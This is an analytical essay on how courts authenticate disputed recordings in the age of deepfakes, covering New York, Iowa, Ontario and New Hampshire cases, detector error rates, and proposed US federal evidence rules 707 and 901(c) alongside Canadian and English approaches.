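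An FBI agent had found the videos on the computer of a man in Syracuse who had no connection with the family. The man told the agent that he had hacked into a security camera, watched a lot of footage and saved some of it. Neither the man nor the mother, the boyfriend or the children testified. The daughter had said in a recorded interview that nobody had touched her, but the family court found her whispered, tearful denial unconvincing.

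The county relied on three pieces of evidence to authenticate the videos. The mother had identified her boyfriend and daughter in screenshots. A state police investigator testified that the living room matched the one in the videos and that he had found similar objects in the home. The FBI agent described how he had obtained the files. The family court admitted the videos and found that the mother had abused her children. It placed them in foster care.

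Chief Judge Wilson (2026) compared the proof of the videos' authenticity in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* with the proof in *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 robbery case. In *Patterson*, the shop's owner gave the police a surveillance tape two weeks after the crime and an officer confirmed that it showed the shop's layout, but the court still found the proof inadequate. In *Matter of M.S.*, the videos were recovered about two and a half years after they were recorded. The man who supplied them was facing prosecution, and he had cut them from a longer feed that nobody recovered.

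According to the opinion, the county's lawyer asked the FBI agent whether he had observed anything that led him to believe that somebody had altered the footage, and he answered "No". Nobody asked whether he had looked for tampering, used a forensic tool, or could say that the videos were unaltered. His answer could mean that he examined the files carefully and found nothing, or that he never examined them for tampering. The same ambiguity arises when a party says that "nothing indicates AI" without saying whether anyone ran a test or how often that test misses fakes.

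Wilson added that broad familiarity with a subject does not teach someone to detect tampering. He cited a 2023 experiment in which people who knew an actor were no better at spotting a deepfake of that actor. The experiment is weak evidence about an agent with digital forensic experience. It gives more reason for caution about the mother's identification, because a good face swap would also look like her daughter.

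### The dissenting judges' objections

Judge Troutman objected that nobody had used the word "deepfake" in the family court and that no evidence suggested fabrication. The mother's lawyer had said only that the video might have been "heavily altered". Troutman thought the matches between the home and the videos were ample proof of authenticity. Judge Singas added that police had found objects from the videos in the boyfriend's bedroom, which had a fingerprint lock and no camera. In one video, the daughter rubbed her arm and the boyfriend asked whether that was where she "got her shot". That video was date-stamped shortly after she had received two vaccinations.

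Some of these details are stronger evidence than others. The hacker had real footage of the living room, so any forgery he made from it would show the right couch and lamp, and matching furniture barely helps distinguish a genuine video from a fake. The remark about the vaccination supports the date stamp, but it could have come from a real, innocent conversation that someone later edited. The objects from the locked bedroom are harder to explain as forgery, because a forger watching the living room would have had to see them there and then add them to the scenes of abuse. Wilson hardly addresses these objects, which is the weakest part of his opinion.

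The judges also disagreed about whether such a forgery was technically possible. Singas cited research papers to argue that no software available in 2019 or 2022 could have invented whole scenes with convincing faces and voices. Wilson replied, citing newspaper articles, that free deepfake tools had been widely available since 2017. They were partly talking about different things. Singas accepted that by 2022 people could convincingly alter or replace the appearance of someone in a real video, but this is much easier than inventing several scenes with speech. Wilson also called the question "beside the point" because the county had to show that the videos were reliable and had not done so.

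A stricter test could also hurt criminal defendants. Singas gave the example of a defendant who offers a video as an alibi. If the prosecution calls it a deepfake, the defendant may have to pay an expert or give up the right to stay silent by testifying that the video is accurate.

Wilson insisted that inadequate proof of authenticity does not mean the videos were false. He also said that child victims need not testify and that the agent, the hacker or somebody else might have given adequate evidence. The ruling nonetheless ended the case against the mother. By then the daughter was an adult and the son, aged 16, was still in foster care.

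### What explains the difference

The woman shown in the Iowa video testified, and the defendant's lawyer could question her about the room, her clothing and the tattoo. In New York, the county had only investigators, who had visited the home after the event and could say what matched. This difference is more important than the origin of the recordings, which cannot explain the different results by itself. The Iowa police never found the device that made their video, whereas the FBI at least had an account of where the New York videos came from.

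The courts also treated doubts about authenticity differently. The Iowa court required the defendant to point to something suspicious about the particular video, while the New York court considered the files' strange history a reason for doubt and required the county to dispel it.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile in how they treat matching details. Wilson reasoned that most fabricated videos reuse real details, so deepfakes have made a match between a video and a home less reliable proof. A forger with real footage of the woman's bedroom and the man's hand could also have reused those details, yet the Iowa court accepted them. The New York result is more surprising because the state's written threshold for authentication resembles the federal one. *Patterson*, a New York precedent, probably explains much of that result. The majority considered its facts almost identical, and no party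 had asked the court to overrule it.

Other decisions that Singas cites are closer to Iowa's. In *Mooney v. State* (2024), Maryland's highest court said that a proponent need not rule out every possibility inconsistent with authenticity. In *United States v. Schram* (2025), a federal appeals court said that the government need not disprove a speculative claim that a child in an image is virtual. In 2019, a Colorado appeals court acknowledged that falsification is always possible but refused to adopt restrictive rules for every recording on that basis. Singas chose these cases to support her side, so they do not show how most courts would rule, but they suggest that the New York decision is unusually strict.

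In the Ontario case *R. v. Medow* (2025), the accused claimed that someone had digitally altered the prosecution's video. According to Mondaq, the judge accepted that an honest witness could authenticate a deepfake by mistake. The judge concluded that a court may admit digital evidence but must then analyse its reliability rigorously rather than presume it. Mondaq does not report how the challenge ended.

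This approach suits a judge sitting without a jury, as in many custody cases, because the same person can admit a recording and later decide it proves little. It gives less protection if the judge cannot forget a vivid video or never does the rigorous analysis.

### What a detector could have added

None of these rulings decided the evidentiary value of a detector's score. The mention of a forensic tool in *Wilson* suggests that one could have supported the agent's testimony, but the opinion sets no standard for such a tool's error rates or for who must explain them. A Mondaq article published more than a year after *Mendones* still described it as unclear how courts would treat the results of commercial detectors. The objection in *Puloka* that the expert did not know how the makers had trained the program would apply equally to a witness who offers a detector's score.

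A detector might not have helped the New York county much. On circulating videos, BitMind's April 2026 detector missed 42% of fakes and correctly passed 86% of authentic videos at its default threshold. If the FBI agent had used a detector with those error rates and it had flagged nothing, the result would have lowered a 50% chance of forgery only to about 33%.

Singas cites a 2023 report which found that highly photorealistic AI-generated images made up less than 1% of the child sexual abuse material in circulation. This is one of the few base-rate estimates to appear in a court opinion. If the initial probability of a fake were 1%, the same detector result would lower it to about 0.5%, so the tool would make little difference. However, the estimate describes material in circulation, not disputed exhibits, and the share has probably grown since 2023.

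The county could have sought more promising evidence. Police had seized the boyfriend's cameras and his home and work computers, but the county offered nothing from those devices at the hearing. A forensic examiner could have searched them for the original recordings, or compared the time stamps and compression of the cameras' footage with those of the three videos. There is also no record that the county sought a statement from the hacker, who had already talked to the FBI without a cooperation agreement.

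Troutman doubted that enough experts exist to examine every disputed video. She cited a 2020 article which estimated that only a handful were qualified to assess deepfakes and that they could charge a great deal. Her worry is realistic for a county agency, and even more so for a parent. But it costs nothing to ask a police witness whether and how he examined the files, or to ask what is on the cameras that the police already hold.

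In *Mendones*, a tool could have helped the judge with the exhibits she left undecided, although the plaintiffs' conduct had made those exhibits more suspect. Suppose that after finding two fakes, she thought each remaining exhibit had an 80% chance of being fake. If the hypothetical tool that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of authentic items had not flagged one of them, that exhibit would still have had a 29% chance of being fake. The same result would have been much more reassuring for an exhibit from a party with no history of forgery.

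### New Hampshire's first deepfake trial

The prosecution of Jaxen Cole differs from the other cases because the disputed recording was the alleged crime. Cole had lawfully obtained police body camera footage of his booking after a 2024 arrest, and in February 2025 he posted a version online. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that he was indicted on two felony counts, which accused him of creating, distributing and presenting an audio likeness of a police officer. A courts spokesperson told the newspaper that the case was the first under a law that took effect on 1 January 2025.

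The statute, the New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, defines a deepfake as media in which someone has digitally altered a person's face, body or voice so that, for example, the person appears to say something they never said. The prosecution told the jury that Cole had made the video to harm or embarrass the officer. His lawyer said that the video was a parody for his followers and that it named neither the officer nor the city, according to The Pulse of NH's *Man Acquitted In New Hampshire's First Deepfake Trial*. These arguments suggest that the state had to prove both that the video was a deepfake and that Cole had made it for a harmful purpose.

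The jury acquitted him of both counts in September 2026, Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. The Pulse of NH report mentions no expert or software evidence, but it is too short to rule any out. It also gives no reasons for the verdict, and American juries do not normally explain acquittals.

The acquittal therefore does not establish that the recording was genuine. A parody defence makes sense only for something invented, so the main dispute was apparently about why Cole made the video. A detector could have correctly flagged the officer's voice as synthetic without helping the jury decide that question. Nor would it help in a civil case where both sides agree that a recording is synthetic but disagree about who made it or whether anyone was supposed to believe it.

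### What case reports leave out

Nobody can count successful forgeries by reading judgments because, as Hazlett told Mach, "a successful deepfake is one that's not going to be detected". The number of reported cases can stay level while the problem grows. Suppose courts receive 100 fakes in one year and detect 20. If they receive 400 better ones the next year and detect 5%, they again detect 20, but the number that succeed rises from 80 to 380.

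Many detected forgeries will not appear in case reports either. If a father's examiner finds an edit in the mother's recording, she may withdraw it and settle, so no judge needs to rule on it. A judge may also exclude an exhibit in a brief, unpublished oral ruling. Family courts often keep their files confidential, as in the British custody case. Jeffrey reports that the legal system has no central record of such incidents, and that some judges want one.

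False claims that evidence is fake are easier to find than successful fakes, at least when a convicted defendant appeals. Mach reports that Canada has no reported civil ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence, and that its few deepfake cases have mostly been criminal ones in which someone claimed that credible evidence was fake. This could be because false claims are more common than fakes, or because accusations have to be made openly while forgers try to avoid attention.

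Appeal decisions rarely settle whether an item is genuine. The Iowa court held that the jury had enough evidence to accept the video, and the New York court held that the county had not offered enough proof of authenticity. Neither court had to decide whether the recording was real. *Mendones* is the only one of the four cases in the table in which a judge found that a disputed exhibit was fake.

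If a tool were tested on old court exhibits, the confirmed fakes would mostly be ones that a judge, an opponent or an examiner had exposed, so they would tend to be cruder than those that went undetected. A tool could do very well on the *Mendones* videos and still miss most competent forgeries. Fakes exposed by a confession or a recovered device would make a fairer test, because their discovery did not depend on how they looked or sounded.

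Such tests also require that the files still exist. The family court ordered the three New York videos destroyed in August 2024, a month after the mother had asked for permission to appeal. Wilson criticised the order, writing that courts should not tolerate the destruction of evidence before all appeals have ended. Although there are strong reasons not to keep recordings of child abuse longer than necessary, nobody can now examine those three files with newer methods, and any later check would depend on finding the original footage on the seized devices.

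## Rules for admitting a machine's result as evidence

Suppose the father in the custody case cannot afford an expert. He runs the mother's recording through the hypothetical tool, prints the page on which the tool flags it, and testifies that he uploaded the file and got this result. The mother's lawyer can question him about the upload, but he knows nothing about the tool's training data or error rates. American evidence law is unclear on whether a fact-finder may consider the printout. A committee of federal judges and lawyers has worked on the question for three years without adopting a rule. Most custody cases are in state courts, which have their own rules, but many states copy the federal ones.

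### The printout under the present rules

Under Rule 901(b)(9), the father must describe the tool and show that it produces an accurate result. The low threshold for authentication also applies here, so he needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the tool accurate. A test in which the tool caught 180 of 200 synthetic phone recordings and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 authentic ones would probably be enough. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying.

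Rule 702, on expert witnesses, is stricter. The party offering the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. Judges also assess the expert's method using a flexible list of factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The table applies these requirements to a detector's flag.

| Requirement | What the party must show about the tool | What could go wrong |
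|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(b)(9) | What the tool does, and that its results are accurate | Little, if there is a test report |
| Rule 702(a): helps the fact-finder | That the result tells the court something it could not judge alone | The page says only "86% fake" |
| Rule 702(b): sufficient facts or data | That the file was good enough to analyse and the training examples included similar speech | Only a forwarded copy exists |
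| Rule 702(c): reliable principles and methods | The five *Daubert* factors below | |
| *Daubert*: testing | Results on items of known origin | The test used only old generators |
| *Daubert*: peer review | That outsiders have examined the method | The developer keeps the model secret |
| *Daubert*: error rate | False alarm and miss rates at the threshold used | The developer reports only overall accuracy |
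| *Daubert*: standards | A fixed version, threshold and procedure | The online version has changed since |
| *Daubert*: general acceptance | That forensic examiners accept the tool for this purpose | They use it only for screening |
| Rule 702(d): reliable application | That the test conditions resembled this case | The test used studio speech |

A good validation record would contain most of these facts. But Rule 702 governs expert testimony, and the father does not claim to be an expert. The mother's lawyer could cite Rule 701, which bars lay witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge. The father would reply that he is only reporting the tool's result rather than giving an opinion of his own.

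The hearsay rule covers statements by people. It would normally stop the father from repeating a neighbour's remark to prove that the recording was fake. But in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, because a program, rather than a person, had produced it. The court treated doubts about the machine as a matter for the authentication rules, so the father would again have to meet Rule 901(b)(9), which sets a low threshold.

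The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin sees one real gap in American rules on AI evidence. According to his abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer, for example, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. He thinks the rules can otherwise cope, because an expert who relies on an AI tool already has to show that it is reliable.

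### What proposed Rule 707 would require

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. Under the first version, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony from a witness. The rule exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales. On 2 May 2025, the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

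Nobody had commented on the draft by November 2025. By the time the comment period closed in February 2026, the committee had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda for its May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). On 7 May it decided not to go ahead with the draft for the time being. Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that it had revised the draft but wanted specialists in AI and law to examine it first.

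The revised version replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The party must ordinarily also provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate, but the draft gives no figure for "low". If the father relied on the 4 false alarms in 200, the mother could point out that the true rate might be as high as 5%.

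A note attached to the draft suggests that judges ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether someone validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether its output can be reproduced. They should also ask whether outsiders have evaluated the system and whether the opponent has access to it. When nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. Most neural detectors have this problem. An expert can overcome it by describing how the developer trained the system and presenting validation studies with low error rates.

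Even this version does not guarantee that anyone can question an expert in front of the jury. A party ordinarily needs the expert to persuade the judge before trial. According to the note, once the judge has admitted the result, the party could present it at trial without the expert. The opponent could then challenge it with reports, data, earlier inconsistent results or their own expert. Furman's committee acknowledges that the lack of cross-examination is a concern, and suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

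This difference between the judge's hearing and the trial largely disappears in a custody case without a jury. The judge has to read the printout to decide whether to admit it, and then has to ignore it after deciding to exclude it. But the judge who weighs the flag will also have heard any expert questioned about it.

### The dispute over Rule 707

Supporters of a rule argue that a party with a poor tool should not be able to avoid a reliability hearing by not calling an expert. Without Rule 707, the father is better off offering the printout himself than calling a careful examiner who would admit the tool's weaknesses. According to Furman, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. His own example is a witness who ran a facial recognition search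 but does not know how the software works.

Some opponents share this aim but think the rule would have the opposite effect. The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm, told the committee that the text would admit more unreliable testimony (*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). Lawyers could, for example, read a rule on evidence "without an expert witness" as permission to do without one. The objection was strong against the first version, which set conditions for such evidence but did not say that an expert was normally necessary. The revised version largely answers it, with a note stating that the standards will "ordinarily be impossible to meet without presenting an expert".

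Other commenters saw no need for a new rule yet and wanted to see how AI develops. They can point out that Rule 702 already applies whenever an expert relies on a tool, and that a judge can exclude a confusing printout under Rule 403. But Rule 403 is weak protection here because it favours admission and does not require the father to show that the tool works. A strict judge might exclude the printout anyway, while another might admit it and tell the mother to dispute its weight.

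The first version's most obvious weakness was its scope. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that it could impose expert standards on location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit, National Law Review reports. Most commenters agreed that "machine-generated" was too broad. The new definition, which comes from a 2020 statute, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans, which read literally includes a thermostat. The rule would exclude ordinary devices mainly because it is limited to evidence that would count as expert testimony, and lawyers would still argue about where that limit falls.

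Even people who want a rule disagree about whether to borrow the standards for human experts. In written testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness at the first hearing objected that readers would have to translate Rule 702 into a world of "machines, models and algorithms", and wanted the committee to write standards for machines instead. This is a good point about the wording, since a detector has no qualifications and forms no opinion. But Furman notes that with separate standards, courts could apply one test to a flag when an expert presents it and another to the same flag when no expert does. The questions in the revised note are a reasonable compromise, because they keep one legal standard but explain what it means for software.

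Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The father could then not repeat the tool's conclusion in court unless an exception applied, just as he could not repeat a neighbour's. He would probably turn to Rule 807, which admits hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and the parties would again argue about error rates. The committee thinks that hearsay law fits AI badly because its remedy is to question the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whom the committee invited to its May meeting, took a middle position in her 2017 article *Machine Testimony*. She argued that a machine's claims can mislead, as a person's can, but need different safeguards, such as access to the program before trial.

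None of these versions solves the problem of cost. Some critics told the committee that having to pay specialists to analyse complex systems would favour wealthy parties. Developers may also refuse to cooperate. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) expects hearings under Rule 707 to require details of error rates, training data and validation studies, which many makers of proprietary tools are reluctant to disclose. A father who bought one report from a website cannot force the company to provide these details. The rule would probably exclude his report. That would protect the mother if her recording is genuine, but it would leave him without his only technical evidence if the recording is forged.

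### Who must prove what about a suspected deepfake

Rule 707 concerns the tool's result. The committee has drafted a separate Rule 901(c) for the disputed recording itself. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If that party succeeds, the one offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. (One sentence in Furman's report puts this second burden on the challenger, but the draft rule makes clear that this is a slip.)

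The second step would require stronger proof from the mother, perhaps a log from her phone. At present, her testimony that she made the recording and knows the father's voice is normally enough to get it admitted. The note to Rule 901(c) states that such testimony will not ordinarily be enough once the challenger has met the first burden, because a witness can honestly mistake a deepfake for a genuine recording.

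Grossman and Grimm had proposed a different second step. Under their revised proposal, the challenger must likewise first show that a jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated the evidence. The party offering the evidence must then show that its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger. They also wanted to amend Rule 901(b)(9) to require a party offering AI evidence to describe the training data and the program and show that it produced a reliable result in the particular case.

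The second steps of the two proposals would lead to different results in close cases. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 55% chance that a shocking video is authentic. Under the committee's draft, the jury would see the video because it is more likely than not authentic. Under the Grossman and Grimm proposal, the judge could still exclude it, on the ground that jurors who decide it is fake will be unable to forget it. The Grossman and Grimm proposal gives more protection against vivid fakes, but its results are less predictable. A genuine recording of threats, for example, is both important evidence and very damaging to the person who made them, so a judge has little guidance in weighing one against the other.

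Neither proposal specifies whether a detector's flag meets the first burden. Suppose a reasonable person would put the chance that the mother's recording is synthetic at 10% before seeing any result. A flag from the hypothetical tool, with its likelihood ratio of 45, raises this to 83%, which is enough to meet the burden. Some tools are only about four times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine recording, like BitMind's detector on circulating videos at its default threshold. A flag from such a tool raises the chance to only about 32%, and the starting chance would have to be about 20% or more for the flag to be enough. A judge therefore cannot decide whether a flag is sufficient without knowing the tool's error rates and considering the rest of the case.

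A challenger might be able to use a flag at this stage without an expert, because the revised Rule 707 covers evidence presented at trial, and a judge deciding a preliminary question can usually consider material that the rules would keep from a jury. The draft does not require challengers to disclose how many tools they tried. A father who reported only the one false alarm could therefore force the mother to find expensive proof, which she may be unable to do if her phone is gone. Requiring challengers to disclose every run, with each tool's version and threshold, would reduce this risk with little extra work.

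Some challengers would have no usable flag because a combined detector may not reach a consensus, as happened in the two trials Grossman described to The Canadian Press. A father with that result would have to look for inconsistent metadata or a witness.

The draft also leaves out some forgeries because it covers only fabrication by generative AI. If the mother in the British case faked the father's threat with ordinary editing software, as the ABA Journal's account suggests, her recording would have to meet only the usual low threshold, even though the harm to him would be the same. The committee has asked whether the rule should cover all AI, but even that version would not cover a recording that someone cut and rearranged by hand.

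### Waiting for more cases

The committee sees no need to amend Rule 901 for now. Furman says this is because there are few examples, and cites the survey in which only 15 federal judges reported a deepfake challenge. The committee intends to keep a finished draft ready in case it needs one, since technology changes faster than the rules.

Those who think existing rules are enough can point to how courts already handle unsupported claims. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in that case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York set aside a defence win after the defence lawyer claimed without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The Iowa court in *Amyda* needed no new rule to require evidence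 about the particular video, a requirement close to the first step of Rule 901(c).

These decisions deal well with false claims of fakery but protect less well against well-made fakes. Under the present rule, even if a father produces good evidence of cloning, the court can still admit the recording because a reasonable jury might believe the mother. Training judges to ask about metadata and original devices will help them notice such cases but does not raise the threshold for admission. The draft's second step would raise it, but would also make it harder for people with few supporting records to get genuine recordings admitted.

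On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from panels of experts in Boston. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panel on Rule 707 struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from ordinary uses of software, which suggests that the new definition still leaves the rule's scope unclear. The law firm describes the committee as apparently split on deepfakes. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of corporations and defence lawyers, had asked the committee beforehand, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, to consider whether either rule was necessary.

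Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect there to be any scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can no longer tell the output of the latest models from authentic media. Furman replied, in effect, that courts had still not seen many cases. If Anderson is right, a detector's flag will seldom satisfy the first step of Rule 901(c), and parties will have to rely on provenance records, devices and witnesses. Her prediction is about images, however, and detectors can remain useful against older or cheaper generators, which some forgers will keep using.

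Baker Botts reports no vote on either draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they changed their minds, the revised Rule 707 would take years to come into force, because the committee would have to publish it for comment again. The committee published its previous amendment for comment in August 2024 and expected it to take effect on 1 December 2026 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). At that pace, a rule published in August 2027 would take effect in December 2029.

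### Canada and England

Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act puts the burden of authenticating an electronic document on the person who offers it, but the threshold is the low one described earlier. According to *Social Media Evidence in Canada Part 2* (2021), the Saskatchewan Court of Appeal suggested in *R. v. Hirsch* that the Act merely wrote down the older judge-made rule, although its provisions are much broader. For instance, section 31.3 lets a court presume that an electronic records system is sound if there is evidence that the computer was working properly and no evidence to the contrary.

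These provisions would probably let the father prove that his printout is a true copy of what the tool displayed, but they do not show that the tool's conclusion is reliable. The Canadian rules on expert opinion are more relevant to reliability. Since *R. v. Mohan* (1994), they have required a properly qualified expert. A program cannot be one, so the father could reasonably expect an objection if he offered the result alone.

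The Canadian Judicial Council's new guidance on digital media suggests that courts may not need new powers. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) says that a judge can hold a separate hearing on whether to exclude a suspect item, or can admit it and give it less weight. In *R. v. Flett*, the accused said that Snapchat videos of them with a handgun were deepfakes, but the court found that the accused had only raised the "spectre of AI". According to Lee, the Ontario court in *R. v. Medow* also rejected a claim that police body camera footage had been manipulated, because nothing supported it.

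The council is stricter about judges who use AI themselves. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that the council's guidelines forbid federally appointed judges from uploading court documents to tools outside the court's control, and from using AI to decide factual questions or assess credibility. A judge who privately ran the mother's recording through a public detector would probably break the first rule, and one who relied on the result would come close to breaking the second. Yet the guidelines also say that judges generally need not disclose their individual use of AI. This is a poor default for authenticity tools, because the parties cannot challenge a result they don't know about.

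Ontario is preparing new rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that worked on them, describes the proposals. A party who offers AI-generated evidence may have to identify the system, explain how its developers trained it, give the inputs and prompts, and support its validity and reliability. If a party does not disclose the use of AI, the court would presume the evidence inadmissible unless its value as proof exceeds its prejudicial effect. This test is close to the one Grossman and Grimm proposed. The final wording was still confidential in November 2026, but the committee's chair had advised judges to use the draft as a guide. The Toronto Lawyers' Association doubted that new rules were needed.

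The disclosure rule suits the father's printout well, since it would make him reveal the tool and its training before anyone relied on the result. But if the mother used an AI noise-reduction app to make quiet speech audible and did not think to mention it, her genuine recording could be presumed inadmissible. Whether that happens depends largely on how the final text treats ordinary enhancement.

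The next table compares who has to show what about a disputed item.

| Rule or proposal | What the challenger must show first | What the party offering the item must show |
|---|---|---|
| Present federal rules | Nothing | A reasonable jury could find it authentic |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | A reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated it | It is more likely than not authentic |
| Grossman and Grimm | A jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated it | Its value as proof outweighs the prejudice |
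| Canada Evidence Act, section 31.1 | Nothing | Evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is authentic |
| Ontario proposal | It contains AI-generated content that nobody disclosed | Its value as proof exceeds the prejudice |

Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English prosecutors had to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, which left courts with the older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence of a fault. The Post Office then obtained hundreds of convictions of branch managers using accounting records from Horizon, a faulty computer system. Defendants had to point to a fault in software that only the Post Office and its supplier could inspect. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice, which still treated the presumption as current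 law, asked for evidence on how to change it.

Even where the presumption applies, it would not answer the main question about an authenticity tool, which is whether its result is correct. A detector with a 2% false alarm rate can be working properly when it flags a genuine recording, because errors at that rate are part of its normal operation. It can also be hard to tell whether a tool is working properly. A software bug in the combined detector disabled three of its five scores without warning. An opponent who has only the printout could not discover such a fault, and would be in much the same position as the branch managers.

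### Experts appointed by the court

Rule 706 offers another way to put a human between the tool and the fact-finder. A federal judge can appoint an expert on the judge's own initiative or when a party asks, and can invite the parties to suggest names. The expert must report any findings to both sides. Either side can question the expert under oath before trial, call the expert as a witness and cross-examine them. The parties can still hire their own experts.

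In the custody case, a court-appointed examiner could run a properly tested tool once, with a fixed version and threshold, and report the result alongside the metadata and the phone's log. This would remove the father's incentive to try several tools until one flags the recording. The mother could ask the examiner whether noise reduction might have caused the flag. The court could also order both parents to hand over their devices. Without them, the examiner might have little more to work with than the father had.

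Under the rule, the parties in most civil cases pay the expert's fee, and the judge decides how they share it. A judge could charge most of it to the wealthier parent, but if both parents are poor, there would still be nobody to cover the fee. Federal judges have also rarely used the rule. In a Federal Judicial Center study published in 1993, about 80% of the judges who answered had never appointed an expert. Family courts may be more willing, since they already appoint professionals to assess children and parents, and the university panels that Judge Yew suggested would give them a list of experts.

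A neutral expert can also be too persuasive. Rule 706 lets the judge decide whether to tell jurors that the court appointed the expert, and jurors who know this may stop looking for mistakes. A judge sitting without a jury always knows that the court appointed the expert. The examiner should therefore report the tool's error rates and the limits of its tests as fully as a party's expert would. The examiner should also give both parents the raw score and the file the tool analysed, so that someone else can repeat the work.

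## Who is responsible for the decision

Suppose a judge in a custody case appoints an examiner, who runs the mother's recording through the hypothetical tool and reports that the tool flagged it. The judge finds that the recording is synthetic and places the child with the father. A year later, the original turns up on the mother's old phone and shows that the recording was genuine. The judge is responsible for the finding, but the mistake may have begun with the developer's test data, the examiner's choice of tool, or a lawyer's failure to ask about either.

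### From the developer to the judgment

The table sets out who answers for what. The rules come from different legal systems, so no single court imposes all of them.

| Who | Answers for | Rule or guidance | What could have gone wrong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Documenting what the tool does and how often it fails | EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 13, for high-risk systems | No test on compressed phone speech, and no warning about it |
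| Forensic examiner | The opinion and the method behind it | England's forensic code and Criminal Procedure Rules, Part 19 | Nobody had validated the method for such recordings |
| Lawyer | Inquiry into the evidence, and candour towards the court | American Bar Association Model Rules 1.1 and 3.3 | The mother's lawyer never asked for the error rates |
| Judge | The finding and the reasons for it | Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 52(a), and New York's guidance for judges | The judge treated the flag as proof |
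| Court administration | Choosing tools and training staff | New York's interim AI policy | Officials checked the tool's security but not its accuracy |

Responsibility starts with the developer because nobody else in the case knows how the software was trained. According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, quoted in Timelex's *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement*, poorly documented and opaque systems can hamper the right of defence. Article 13 requires a high-risk system's instructions to state its accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. In the United States, pressure on developers comes mainly from buyers and admissibility hearings.

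If a tool's result is challenged, the examiner cannot pass the challenge on to the developer. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, summarise the English rules for criminal cases, which require examiners to show that their methods are valid, keep records that let another competent practitioner repeat the work, and give objective and unbiased opinions. An examiner who reports a tool's flag is therefore responsible for the decision to use that tool on that kind of recording.

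Model Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to offer evidence they know is false, and requires them to take reasonable remedial measures if they find out later. A flag from a detection tool seldom amounts to knowledge under the rule. If 1 in 100 recordings is fake, even a flag from the hypothetical tool leaves a 69% chance that the recording is authentic. If the mother's own lawyer gets such a flag, the sensible response is to question her and ask for the phone before deciding whether to offer the recording. The father's lawyer has a matching duty. Lawyers must not call evidence fake without a good-faith basis, according to *Deepfakes in Courtrooms*, the Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of a 2025 webinar for American state judges.

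A lawyer's duty of candour may not cover tests run in private. Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence* that a New York court has given a litigant's AI prompts conditional protection as trial preparation material. If courts extend this protection to detector results, a lawyer who has tried several tools might not have to volunteer the unhelpful results unless a rule requires disclosure of every run.

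Rule 52(a) requires a federal judge sitting without a jury to state the findings of fact, and states have their own versions. New York's advisory committee on AI tells judges that they may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and that they should independently check its output before relying on it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set a similar limit in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Singh and Devi report that it allowed a sentencing judge to use a secret risk-assessment program but warned that such a program could not be the only basis for a decision. A judge can meet that requirement by mentioning other factors, even if they had no influence.

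Court administrators decide which tools are available to judges. In New York, a technology division approves AI products for court staff, and the interim policy requires AI training. Williams points out that approval means a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. A judge could easily wrongly assume that an approved detector is accurate.

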